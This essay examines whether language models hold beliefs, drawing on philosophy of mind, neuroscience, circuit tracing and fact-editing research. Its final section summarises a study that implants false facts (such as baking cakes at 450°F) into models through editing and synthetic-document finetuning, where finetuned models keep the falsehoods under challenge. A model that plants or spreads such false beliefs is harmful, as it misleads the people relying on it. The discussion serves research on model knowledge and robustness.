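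This is a fair point about what the agent learns during a session, such as where the bug is, but it applies much less to what the agent learned in training. A model that treats kangaroos as marsupials on Monday will normally do the same on Tuesday, in a new session with a new user. Some products also keep notes from earlier sessions and put them back into the prompt, which preserves a little of what the agent learned in those sessions.

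### Zebras in overcoats

Dennett once told an audience that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, and guessed that this had never occurred to any of them. Most people would say the audience already believed it, but it is hard to think that anyone had stored it.

Philosophers call such beliefs tacit (the planet examples in the first section were also tacit beliefs). Schwitzgebel illustrates how many there could be with Cynthia, who has four bottles of a cheap lager in the door of her fridge. We could describe what she believes about them in terms of location, price, brand, number and so on. With nine such variables and ten possible values for each, she could have a billion closely related beliefs. Storing even one per cent of them separately would mean storing ten million items.

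Representationalists in the 1970s and 1980s responded by distinguishing core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from them. But this definition counts too many things as beliefs. If you know that a number is divisible by 3 only when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, you can quickly work out that 112 isn't, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Yet you probably didn't believe this until you did the sum. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which you already have, from a mere disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief you don't have yet. Before you did the sum, you seem to have had only a disposition to believe that 112 isn't divisible by 3.

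Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold a stricter view, on which people literally believe only what they have stored, and whether they have stored a given thing is an empirical question. Other things being equal, retrieving an item should take less time than inferring one, so a person who has stored only that there are eight planets should agree with that faster than with "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that other things often aren't equal, since recalling an old password can take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate such differences from the time it takes to understand the sentences. The stricter view also has the awkward implication that Dennett's listeners didn't believe that zebras don't wear overcoats until he mentioned it.

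The test is hard to apply to a language model for a different reason. A standard model puts every token through the same number of layers, so a one-word answer takes about as long to produce whether the model derived it or retrieved it. A researcher would have to look for other signs, such as whether the model can answer straight away or needs to write out intermediate steps.

On the representational account, people can tacitly believe things they have never stored, but only if those things follow from core beliefs, which are stored. If a network's weights contain no stored propositions, it has no core beliefs and so no tacit ones. Tacit belief would then be a precedent for a network that works out every answer afresh only if producing the right answer quickly and reliably were enough for belief, and the case of 112 suggests that it isn't.

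You hadn't stored either the fact about zebras or the fact about 112, and you could derive both in a moment. I think the dispositional account better explains the difference between them. Before anyone mentioned it, a photograph of a wild zebra in an overcoat would have astonished you, and you would have packed for a safari without expecting to see one. The fact about 112 had no such influence. If a friend had said, wrongly, that 112 is divisible by 3, you might have nodded. You already had most of the relevant dispositions about zebras, but for 112 you had little more than the disposition to reach the answer if someone asked.

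The same comparison makes sense for a network. If a language model says kangaroos are marsupials only when asked whether they are, it has something like your attitude to 112. If it also gives a kangaroo a pouch in a story, objects when a list of placental mammals includes kangaroos, and infers that a newborn kangaroo must be tiny, its attitude is much closer to yours to the zebras, even if it computes each response from scratch.

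A person who works out that 112 isn't divisible by 3 can usually remember the answer for a while, and so gains something they wouldn't gain by recalling that Paris is in France. But a network's weights don't change when it answers either kind of question. The new answer may stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation, but the trained model has gained no belief.

### Believing in some settings and not others

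The persistence premise also assumes that there is a definite fact about what someone believes even when they are not using the belief. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it at lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. In some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

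If we say that her belief changes with the situation, we still have to say what she believes while she is working hard on a client's account and not thinking about her son. Schwitzgebel answers that she is in between believing and not believing. This isn't the same as being 60% confident, since she is quite sure at lunch and quite sure of the opposite at two in the morning. Once we know how she is disposed to act, think and feel in each setting, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

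Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there may be more to find out. On their view the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another, and different situations draw on different fragments. Lewis confessed to an example: he believed that Nassau Street in Princeton and a nearby railway ran in perpendicular compass directions, and also that they were parallel. Geraldine could have both beliefs in storage all the time, even at work. (Fragments would also help with tacit belief. Anything at all follows from a contradiction, so if people tacitly believed whatever they could derive from everything they had stored, Lewis would have believed that zebras wear overcoats.)

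On the fragment view, Geraldine has two beliefs that last through the working day. On Schwitzgebel's view, she has a lasting mixture of dispositions, and we can't simply say that she has the belief or that she lacks it. On both views, her thought at lunch isn't all that she believes about her son.

Language models are often in Geraldine's position. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. The replies they consider include that every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, and that a model may say something other than what it believes. Behavioural tests might help to decide between these. But inconsistency on one topic wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs, just as it doesn't show that Geraldine has none. It matters how widespread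 the inconsistency is. Schwitzgebel notes that if most people were like Geraldine about most things, there would be little point in describing anybody by what they believe. There would be just as little point in describing a model by what it believes about kangaroos if it reversed itself with every rephrasing, and the reason would be its inconsistency, not the fact that it works out each answer afresh.

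### What if the patterns are only judgments?

A defender of activation patterns can accept all this and answer that the patterns are candidates for judgments, not beliefs. Judgments are the occurrent states that Chalmers assigns to activations. They are supposed to be brief, so an activation pattern's brevity doesn't rule it out as a judgment.

That reply works against the transience argument, but anyone who gives it has to accept that an activation pattern isn't a standing belief. A researcher who finds a judgment in the activations therefore hasn't yet found a belief. In people, judgment and belief can differ. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if this were false. On Schwitzgebel's account, the person occurrently judges that the races are equal, but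 their dispositions put them in between believing it and not believing it. If we could read only the judgment, we would get the person's attitude wrong. We would also miss whatever they weren't thinking about at the time, which for any person is nearly everything they believe.

It is also unclear whether a system could have judgments and nothing else. When you judge that a bridge is closed, you normally take another route, and you remember the closure for at least as long as the drive. If a state affected nothing that came after it, it would be hard to see why it was a judgment rather than an idle thought. A language model's activations do affect later words in the same conversation, so they pass this minimal test. How much more a judgment requires is partly a question about representation.

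By one argument, activations are better candidates for belief than weights. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer ought to change it when faced with strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. Weights stay fixed while a model is in use, so whatever they encode can't respond to evidence that a user supplies. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that activations can respond, because models adapt to the prompt. They suggest that a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs while its lasting representations, which guide what it does, don't count as beliefs.

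Helton's condition and the persistence premise together would mean that a network has no beliefs, because its weights can't change in use and its activations don't last. I doubt that this shows much about networks. A person's beliefs both last and change, but that doesn't require any single physical state to do both. In people, too, one process may register new evidence and another may keep the result. The more significant difference is that a model usually doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation, whereas a person often does.

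### The same argument applied to brains

Nerve cells signal with electrical impulses that last about a millisecond. The pattern of firing in your brain when you think about kangaroos is gone soon after you turn to something else. If activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs, so are patterns of firing in the brain.

Neuroscientists generally think that long-term memory depends on lasting changes within cells and in the connections between them, rather than on continuous firing. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the recorded electrical activity of the brain stops, and patients can wake up with their old memories intact. The physical trace a memory leaves is called an engram.

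In *Engram Cells Retain Memory under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015), Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues tested what such a trace consists of. They altered mice so that cells in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, would make a light-sensitive protein if active during a particular period. An antibiotic in the food kept this labelling switched off until shortly before training. For training, they gave the mice mild foot shocks in a certain chamber. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the mice with a drug that blocks the making of new proteins, which cells need to strengthen their connections, and the others with salt water.

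The next day the researchers put the mice back in the chamber. The salt-water group froze, as frightened mice do, but the drugged group froze much less, as if they had forgotten. Later the researchers put both groups in a different chamber and used light to make the labelled cells fire. This time both groups froze about equally. The drugged mice still had some lasting trace of the training, although the original chamber no longer brought it out.

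The team also found that labelled cells in the salt-water group had stronger connections than their unlabelled neighbours, and that the drug removed this difference. But in both groups, labelled cells in one part of the hippocampus were still especially likely to connect to labelled cells in the next. The researchers proposed that the memory was stored in which cells were connected, and that the stronger connections were needed to retrieve it.

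Shining light on cells is a crude substitute for remembering, and freezing shows that a mouse is afraid but not exactly what it remembers. A mouse's fear of a chamber is also very different from a belief about marsupials. Still, the result shows clearly enough that the firing that produced the freezing was brief, and that what made that firing possible had lasted through days in which the mice did other things.

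A neuroscientist could make the same transience argument about people by replacing "activation pattern" with "pattern of firing". The sensible conclusion would be that standing beliefs aren't patterns of firing and that we should look for them in whatever lasts. No one would infer that people have no beliefs. So anyone who thinks that brains have beliefs and artificial networks don't needs a different reason. One possible reason is that brains keep changing their connections as they are used, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed. Another is that a memory may have its own group of cells, as the labelling experiment suggests, while a network may spread every fact across the same weights.

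## Could the lasting belief be a disposition held in the weights?

If standing beliefs lie in whatever lasts, the obvious place to look for a network's beliefs is its weights. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like this to Ramsey and colleagues. Network A has a lasting disposition to produce a certain activation pattern whenever it receives "Dogs have fur", just as sugar is soluble even while it is dry. On Block and Jackson's proposal, that disposition is the belief that dogs have fur.

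The disposition should include giving a high output, since Network A has patterns for false statements too. With that addition, the proposal avoids the transience argument, because a network can have many idle dispositions at once. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last, but object that they are "not the right sort of enduring states".

### Inspector Clouseau and the butler

A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season. He also believes that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying.

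Either belief would have been enough for Clouseau to reach his conclusion. He may have thought of the train and never of the hotel, or the other way round, or he may have used both. He may even have reached the conclusion last week and now be reporting it. As in Alice's case, people assume that there is normally a fact about which of these happened.

Ramsey and colleagues see no way to draw these distinctions for a network. When it receives a statement *p*, it produces a certain pattern. It also has dispositions to produce other patterns when it receives *q* (the train is out of service) or *r* (the hotel is closed). It is unclear what it would mean to say that the disposition concerning *q* helped to produce the reaction to *p* while the one concerning *r* did not, because both depend on the same weights, and the network uses all its weights every time.

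The objection is about causal discreteness, the part of functional discreteness that lets one belief be active while another is idle. This is different from each belief having its own location, and two dispositions with a shared physical basis may still be active separately. Copper conducts both heat and electricity well, largely because of the same free electrons. When a copper pan spreads the heat of a flame, its ability to conduct heat is active but its ability to conduct electricity is not.

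We can tell the pan's dispositions apart because they have different triggers and effects. Clouseau's two beliefs have the same trigger, the butler's story, and the same effect, the conclusion that he is lying. To tell which belief led Clouseau to that conclusion, we would have to find something that happened between the trigger and the effect, such as a thought about the train.

Network A takes in one statement, computes four hidden values and gives an answer, so it has no stage at which it could produce the pattern for a second statement and use it as a premise. It's therefore not surprising that we can't say which premise it used. It comes closest to inference in its high output for "Cats have legs", which wasn't in its training list. We could find out whether this output depended on "Dogs have legs" by leaving that statement out and retraining from the same initial weights. We would then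 know which examples had shaped the weights, but not which belief was active when the network answered. To test the objection fairly, we need a network that uses one fact to reach another.

### Facts that share weights

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel argued that stored facts can share weights without all being active every time the network runs, and they offered their small network as an example. An even simpler case shows how this is possible.

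Take a single output unit with two inputs, no bias, and no function *f*, so that its activation is just the weighted sum. We want it to respond with 3 to the input (1, 1) and with 1 to the input (1, −1). A standard recipe is to multiply each input by the desired response, divide by 2 (the squared length of each input), and add the results:

$$w = \tfrac{3}{2}(1,\,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,\,-1) = (1.5,\,1.5) + (0.5,\,-0.5) = (2,\,1)$$

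The weights 2 and 1 give the right responses, since 2 + 1 = 3 for the input (1, 1) and 2 − 1 = 1 for (1, −1). Each weight helps to store both associations, but the second can be deleted without affecting the response to the first input. Its share of the weights is 0.5 and −0.5, which adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the response to (1, 1). If we remove that share, both weights become 1.5, so the response to (1, 1) is still 3, while the response to (1, −1) falls to 0.

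Ramsey answered Forster and Saidel that the parts of their network that were causally discrete weren't truly distributed, and the parts that were distributed weren't really discrete. We can make a similar complaint about the two-weight example. Instead of the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, consider their sum and their difference:

$$2x_1 + x_2 = 1.5\,(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

In this description, each association has its own weight, 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Perhaps the associations were stored separately all along, and the storage only looked distributed because we were using the wrong description.

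That is reasonable, but it makes the original argument harder to make. If storage counts as distributed only when no description of the network separates the facts, then showing that every weight serves many facts doesn't establish that storage is distributed. Ramsey and colleagues relied on that inference for Network A. They had conceded that a hidden discrete code might exist, and the example shows that such a code can be quite ordinary.

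The example works perfectly only because the two inputs are at right angles. If they overlapped, the recipe would make each association slightly disturb the other's response, and in a large network thousands of small disturbances might add up. In 1991 Gerard O'Brien and Stich debated causal holism, the idea that everything a network has stored affects everything it does. Something like this is true when inputs overlap, but the contributions can differ greatly in size. The moon's gravity affects every thrown ball, but we don't mention it when we explain why a ball went through a window. If the belief that cats have fur has an equally tiny effect on a call to the emergency services, a common-sense explanation of the call can leave it out.

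The network here also simply adds the contributions of the associations, so we can determine how much each one contributed. Units with a function *f* can respond to a combination of inputs in a way that they wouldn't respond to either input alone. It may then be impossible to determine how much each input contributed, although we can still say that both were needed.

### Regions of activation space and weight space

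Another answer to Ramsey and colleagues is that they looked for beliefs at too low a level. *Beyond Eliminativism*, an early paper by Clark, argues that a good higher-level description may group physically quite different mechanisms. Everyday talk of beliefs may group mechanisms in this way even if it doesn't pick out separate states of the machinery.

The philosopher Paul Churchland described a network that distinguished mines from rocks, and suggested that a network could represent situations as specific as a mouse eating sesame seeds. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark supposes that a creature behaves in as many complicated ways as we do, and that a distinct region of its activation space is devoted to the fact that the mouse is eating sesame seeds. Clark finds it hard to see what more anyone could want in an inner state that corresponds to the belief.

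But when the network isn't in that region, nothing in its current activity corresponds to the mouse. Only its disposition to enter the region lasts, so this account of standing belief is the dispositional proposal again. Clark also doubts that we will find such convenient regions. Brain damage often causes oddly specific losses, which suggests that many subsystems handle different fragments of what we call knowing a person or recognising an object. If so, there may be no single network with a region for the mouse and the seeds.

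Stich (1994) raises a different problem in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark. The hidden activations that a pattern produces change gradually during training. Stich asks when they begin to represent the pattern, whether they represent it better as the network improves, and when they would *mis*represent it. Clark doesn't answer these questions in the book. The first is less of a problem for a dispositionalist, who already expects people to have beliefs more or less fully. But any account of representation has to explain misrepresentation.

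Smolensky also argued for finding beliefs at a higher level. One way to make this idea precise uses the weights. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers, so we can think of any network of the same design as a point in a 73-dimensional space. A statement's region is the set of points whose networks give an output above .9 for that statement. A network has the disposition for "Dogs have fur" if its point lies in that statement's region.

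Regions for different statements can overlap, so one point can lie in many of them. Networks A and B are different points in the same region for "Dogs have fur", so they do have something in common. This bears on Fodor's complaint that such networks share nothing relevant. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that placing both networks in the region only restates the fact that both give the right answer. To be useful in psychology, the shared property would have to predict something else, such as how the networks answer new questions about dogs. Ramsey later moved towards Forster and Saidel's view on this part of the argument and revised the position taken in the 1990 paper.

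Even so, regions of weight space don't help with the Clouseau case. A trained network is in all its regions all the time, so it is still in the region for the hotel belief when it uses the train belief. We can tell from the regions which beliefs the network has, but to tell which one it is using, we need to look at what happens during processing.

### Does common sense make claims about the machinery?

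Egan and Bogdan think the demand for causally separate parts comes from philosophers rather than from common sense. Egan points out that children can explain what people do in terms of beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and that there is no evidence that these children have any view about how the brain realises a belief. Adults widely agree about what somebody believes while knowing almost nothing about what beliefs are made of. Egan concludes that folk psychology assumes only that beliefs are inner causes with meaning.

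Egan's view does rule out some cases. If Martians moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control so that it behaved exactly like a person, the robot wouldn't have the beliefs we would naturally ascribe to it, because its behaviour would come from outside. But learning that the brain is a distributed network wouldn't refute folk psychology, because that would take a discovery as strange as the Martian one about most of the people we know.

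Bogdan goes further, suggesting that everyday psychology may work like our everyday ideas about physical objects, which help us pick things up and walk round them without tracking their atoms. If I predict that David won't step on the beach because he believes the sand is hot, I may be extrapolating from my own experience of hot sand. David's inner states must have some causal connection to his movements, but my explanation may not be an attempt to trace it.

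That fits many predictions, but people sometimes care very much which belief led to an action. Suppose a manager turned down a pregnant applicant, believing both that she was pregnant and that she lacked experience. A tribunal may have to decide which belief led to the decision. As in Clouseau's case, people asking this assume that beliefs sometimes act separately, without needing a theory of the brain or assuming anything about where in the head the beliefs are. Egan can accept this, but the difficulty about Alice's case remains.

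Egan also notes that the theories Fodor favours, which treat beliefs as sentence-like, face a similar difficulty. Their defenders haven't explained how a tacit belief, which the mind has to derive from stored ones, could play a part in a particular inference. If Clouseau had never stored "the morning train is out of service" and would have had to work it out from a notice about engine repairs, his belief about the train would raise much the same problem.

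Clark eventually gave up the assumption that beliefs are causes in any straightforward sense. According to *Dealing in Futures*, to say that somebody believes something is to comment on a whole range of abilities, and the only thing that carries the content may be the whole person in their surroundings. On this view, the tribunal's question has no answer of the kind the tribunal wanted. Clark also had to deal with robots that behave well for the wrong reasons, such as one that looks up every response in an enormous table. According to Stich, Clark excluded them by adding two conditions for grasping a concept: being able to judge that one once misapplied it, and sometimes having conscious experiences that involve it. Stich was fairly sure that his cat couldn't meet the first condition, though some of his family would insist that the cat had beliefs.

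A more moderate reply is to weaken what common sense requires. In *Classical and Connectionist Models*, Corbi (1993) rejects the claim that propositional attitudes are basically discrete. He defends a moderate holism, on which they depend on one another but remain partly discrete. This would suit networks in which stored facts interfere slightly with one another. It might also suit the tribunal, since people readily accept that a decision had mixed motives. They would find it harder to accept that nearly all of a person's beliefs contributed equally to every decision.

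By 1994 Stich thought that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to try to settle by reflection alone how discrete people assume beliefs to be. Psychologists had found that many people expect a ball to go on curving after it leaves a curved tube, which the psychologists would not have learned by consulting their own intuitions. Everyday assumptions about the mind may be just as surprising. In the review and in a reply to Clark and Smolensky written with Ted Warfield, Stich also doubted that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them.

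### Tracing the way from Dallas to Austin

Answering Clouseau's question requires a network that gets from one fact to another, and a way to see the steps. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

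The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. It gives the same answer either way, just as Clouseau reaches the same conclusion whether he reasons from the train or the hotel.

Individual units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, with about 30 million units called features. Only a small fraction are active on any one input, and researchers can often tell what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the method keeps the attention proportions from the model's own run and adds corrections wherever the substitute's results differ from the original's.

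With the attention proportions fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum, as in the two-weight example. An earlier feature *s* contributes to a later feature *t* the amount

$$c_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activation of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of the connection between them along all the direct routes that this prompt leaves open. A feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing, however strong its connections are. Adding up the contributions gives a diagram of which features led to which others and to the answer.

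The researchers grouped related features by hand. In the diagram, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" lead to others that make the model likely to name a capital city. These and the Texas features together activate features that favour the word "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. So for this prompt, the answer to the Clouseau question seems to be "both".

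A diagram of the substitute might not describe the original model accurately, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original. They suppressed the Texas features and replaced them with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". The method also worked for places that aren't American states, and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though some of these swaps required larger changes to the activations.

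The swaps are much better evidence than the diagram alone. If the answer had depended only on the direct association with "Dallas", replacing the Texas representation wouldn't have changed the answer to the capital of the new place, because the prompt still said "Dallas". The swaps don't rule out some contribution from the direct association, since a strong enough intervention on the Texas representation could have outweighed it.

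The researchers acknowledged the method's limits. It gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly published cases where it worked. It takes the attention proportions as given, so it doesn't explain why a head moved information from one word and not another. The corrections stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. Each diagram covers a single prompt, so the model may process a reworded question about Dallas differently.

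Asking the model how it reached its answer wouldn't have been enough. In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 along two routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Clouseau might be no better at reporting whether he had reasoned from the train or the hotel.

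### Active states and stored beliefs

For active states, the question that Ramsey and colleagues found senseless in Network A has a sensible answer in at least some cases. While the model was answering about Dallas, a state related to Texas affected its answer, and no corresponding state related to California did. A question that either of two facts could settle would match the Clouseau example even more closely. For instance, a model might deny that Napoleon flew to Moscow because it has learned that there were no aeroplanes in 1812, or that he went overland with his army. A trace could in principle show features for one fact, the other or both.

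The facts in such a test need to come from training. If the prompt stated that the train was out of service, the trace would show how the model used something it had just read rather than a standing belief.

The case for stored beliefs is less direct. No state in the trace has the content that Austin is the capital of Texas. There are states for Texas, for capitals and for Austin, and the stored fact shows up as the model's step from the first two to the third. People often reason like this too. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained need not have the thought that rain makes streets wet. On a dispositional account, they use their belief about rain and streets simply by drawing that conclusion.

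This gives the dispositional proposal a reply to the Clouseau objection. The model is disposed to go from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and from California and "capital" to Sacramento. In the ordinary run, something inside the network triggered only the first disposition. When the researchers swapped the features, the second disposition produced the answer. It must have been there already, since the researchers changed only the activations, not the weights. So a disposition can be idle on one occasion and active on another, even if it depends on the same weights as another disposition. This was not apparent in Network A because none of its dispositions could trigger another.

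Ramsey and colleagues could object that the trace shows discreteness only in how the dispositions are *used*. It separates features of a substitute network, and the model's own weights may still mix together the steps to Austin and to Sacramento. That is true, and causal discreteness requires nothing more than discrete use. But common sense also assumes that someone could forget the capital of Texas and still remember the capital of California. To test whether the model could lose one fact and keep the other, a researcher has to change the weights, which a trace doesn't do.

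## Are single facts stored separately in the weights of language models?

It is easy to remove one association from the output unit with weights of 2 and 1, which responds with 3 to the input (1, 1) and with 1 to (1, −1). Subtracting that association's share of the weights doesn't change the response to the other input.

We can also replace an association instead of erasing it. Call the input the key, *k*, and the response the value. To give the key a new value *v*\*, we add this to the weights *w*:

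$$\Delta w = \frac{v^* - w \cdot k}{k \cdot k}\,k$$

For example, to raise the unit's response to (1, 1) from 3 to 5, we add (5 − 3)/2 times (1, 1) to the weights, which changes them from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2. The unit then gives 3 + 2 = 5 for (1, 1) and still gives 3 − 2 = 1 for (1, −1). Researchers edit single facts in language models with a larger version of this formula.

### Where the example breaks down

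This edit leaves the other association unchanged only because the keys are at right angles. Suppose instead that the keys are (1, 1) and (1, 0), with the same values of 3 and 1. Weights of 1 and 2 give both correct responses. If we use the formula to reduce the response to (1, 1) to 0, the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and the response to (1, 0) changes from 1 to −0.5. If we subtract (0, 3) instead, the weights become 1 and −1, which give 0 for (1, 1) and still give 1 for (1, 0), because (0, 3) is at right angles to (1, 0). So we can still remove one association without changing others if we know which ones to protect.

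Sometimes one stored response cannot be erased without changing another. Suppose the unit also responds to a third key, (0, 1), with 2. Whatever the weights are, its response to (1, 1) is the sum of its responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so nobody can erase the response to (1, 1) and keep the other two. The response to (1, 1) is then rather like a tacit belief, because it follows from other things the unit has stored.

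Language models use vectors with thousands of dimensions, and a space that large can hold an enormous number of vectors nearly at right angles to one another. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix that is a sum of key–value products for pairs of words. The matrix still returns the right values for each word because the keys barely overlap, though many small overlaps could add up to an error.

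We also can't tell from a unit's weights alone which pair of associations it learned. Storing 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1) gives weights of 2 and 1, but so does storing 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), and so do endless other pairs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the same point about the much larger matrices in language models, and argue that we need to know which inputs a matrix actually receives to choose between the ways of dividing it up.

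The facts could still be separate. A computer file is also just a string of digits until we know which program reads it. But this is another reason why comparing the weights of networks A and B couldn't settle the question.

### Editing what a model says about Paris

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer is a small memory. Leaving out the biases, the layer computes

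$$\text{FeedForward}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

where *kᵢ* is the list of weights leading into unit *i* and *vᵢ* is the list of weights leading out. They conjectured that the key *kᵢ* detects a pattern in the text, and that the value *vᵢ* favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. If there were one unit for each fact, this would be much like the semantic network, with its separate node for "Cats have paws". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that single units are nearly as easy to interpret as the features researchers obtain by training a separate network. But the layer's output is a sum over thousands of units, and many of them respond to several unrelated things.

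In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used keys and values in a way closer to the two-weight example. Their method, ROME, treats the whole second matrix of a feed-forward layer as one memory. The key is the pattern across all the hidden units when the model processes a subject such as "Paris", and the value is the layer's output. The idea that any matrix can work as this kind of memory goes back to 1972, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out.

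Suppose we want a model to say that Paris is in England. ROME records the key *k*\* for Paris and searches for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "England". It then adds a matrix Δ to the weights *W* so that

$$(W + \Delta)\,k^* \approx v^*$$

The added matrix has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in its input and writes along a single direction in its output. ROME also uses statistics about the keys of other subjects, because overlapping keys are a problem here, as they were for (1, 1) and (1, 0).

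Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights. When they instead trained GPT-J further on a new answer, it always gave that answer but got nearly 90% of the test questions about similar subjects wrong. After an edit about Paris, for example, the model should still say that Marseille is in France. ROME's edits did much less damage to such neighbouring facts, and they also carried over to rephrased questions.

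Meng and colleagues also thought that models store facts in the middle feed-forward layers. Their evidence came from causal tracing, in which researchers add random noise to the subject of a prompt, then restore the original activations at one place and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%, and restoring the original activations at certain places brings much of it back.

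*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the tracing result for a fact correlated slightly negatively (−0.13) with the success of the edit, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

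ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so within most layers there can't have been much variation in scores to explain. But if you can overwrite a fact in almost any layer, overwriting it in one layer isn't evidence that the model stored it there. Causal tracing doesn't provide that evidence either, because it tests activations. It shows where information about the Space Needle is during processing, which may not be where the weights store it.

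An edit can also change too little. Someone who came to believe that Dallas is in California would conclude that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Sacramento. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for consequences like this and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the unwanted effects of edits on unrelated knowledge mainly to correlations between the model's internal states for different facts.

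When an edit changes one fact but not the facts that follow from it, the cause could be that the model stores its facts together, but it could equally be that the model stores them too separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas", and a model like that might keep using that route after an edit to "Dallas is in Texas".

More recent evidence suggests that edits like ROME's leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found a single mask, covering a small share of the edited weights, that reversed over 70% of the edits in a test set not used to find it. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits share one mechanism, which leaves the original fact in the feed-forward layers but stops the model from retrieving it.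 An edited model is more like someone who remembers where the keys are but has learned to say "in the drawer" than like Henry, who had forgotten about them.

### The cake at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured the "belief depth" of implanted facts, which requires much more than a changed answer. It has three parts. Generality is how far a model uses the fact in related tasks, and robustness is whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument. Internal similarity is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for things it learned in ordinary training. Generality and robustness are close to the cluster of dispositions that Schwitzgebel identifies with belief, while a representationalist would care more about internal similarity.

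The researchers implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that the training data contradicted, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
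- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

For each false fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried to implant it by three methods. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive sets of instructions to put before the conversation, and used the most effective. For editing, they split the description into single-sentence changes and applied AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME designed to leave other facts unchanged, much as subtracting (0, 3) left the response to (1, 0) unchanged. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, such as news articles and textbook extracts, mixed with 40,000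 ordinary web pages. The invented documents for each fact totaled about 20 million tokens.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than 350°F (about 175°C). To test how generally models applied it, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted and finetuned models generally used the false facts, though less so for the egregious ones. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting only one aspect of a story.

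Prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, while finetuned models mostly kept it. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. Some finetuned models tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong. Longer reasoning also made little difference to the finetuned models. After finetuning, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on 450°F.

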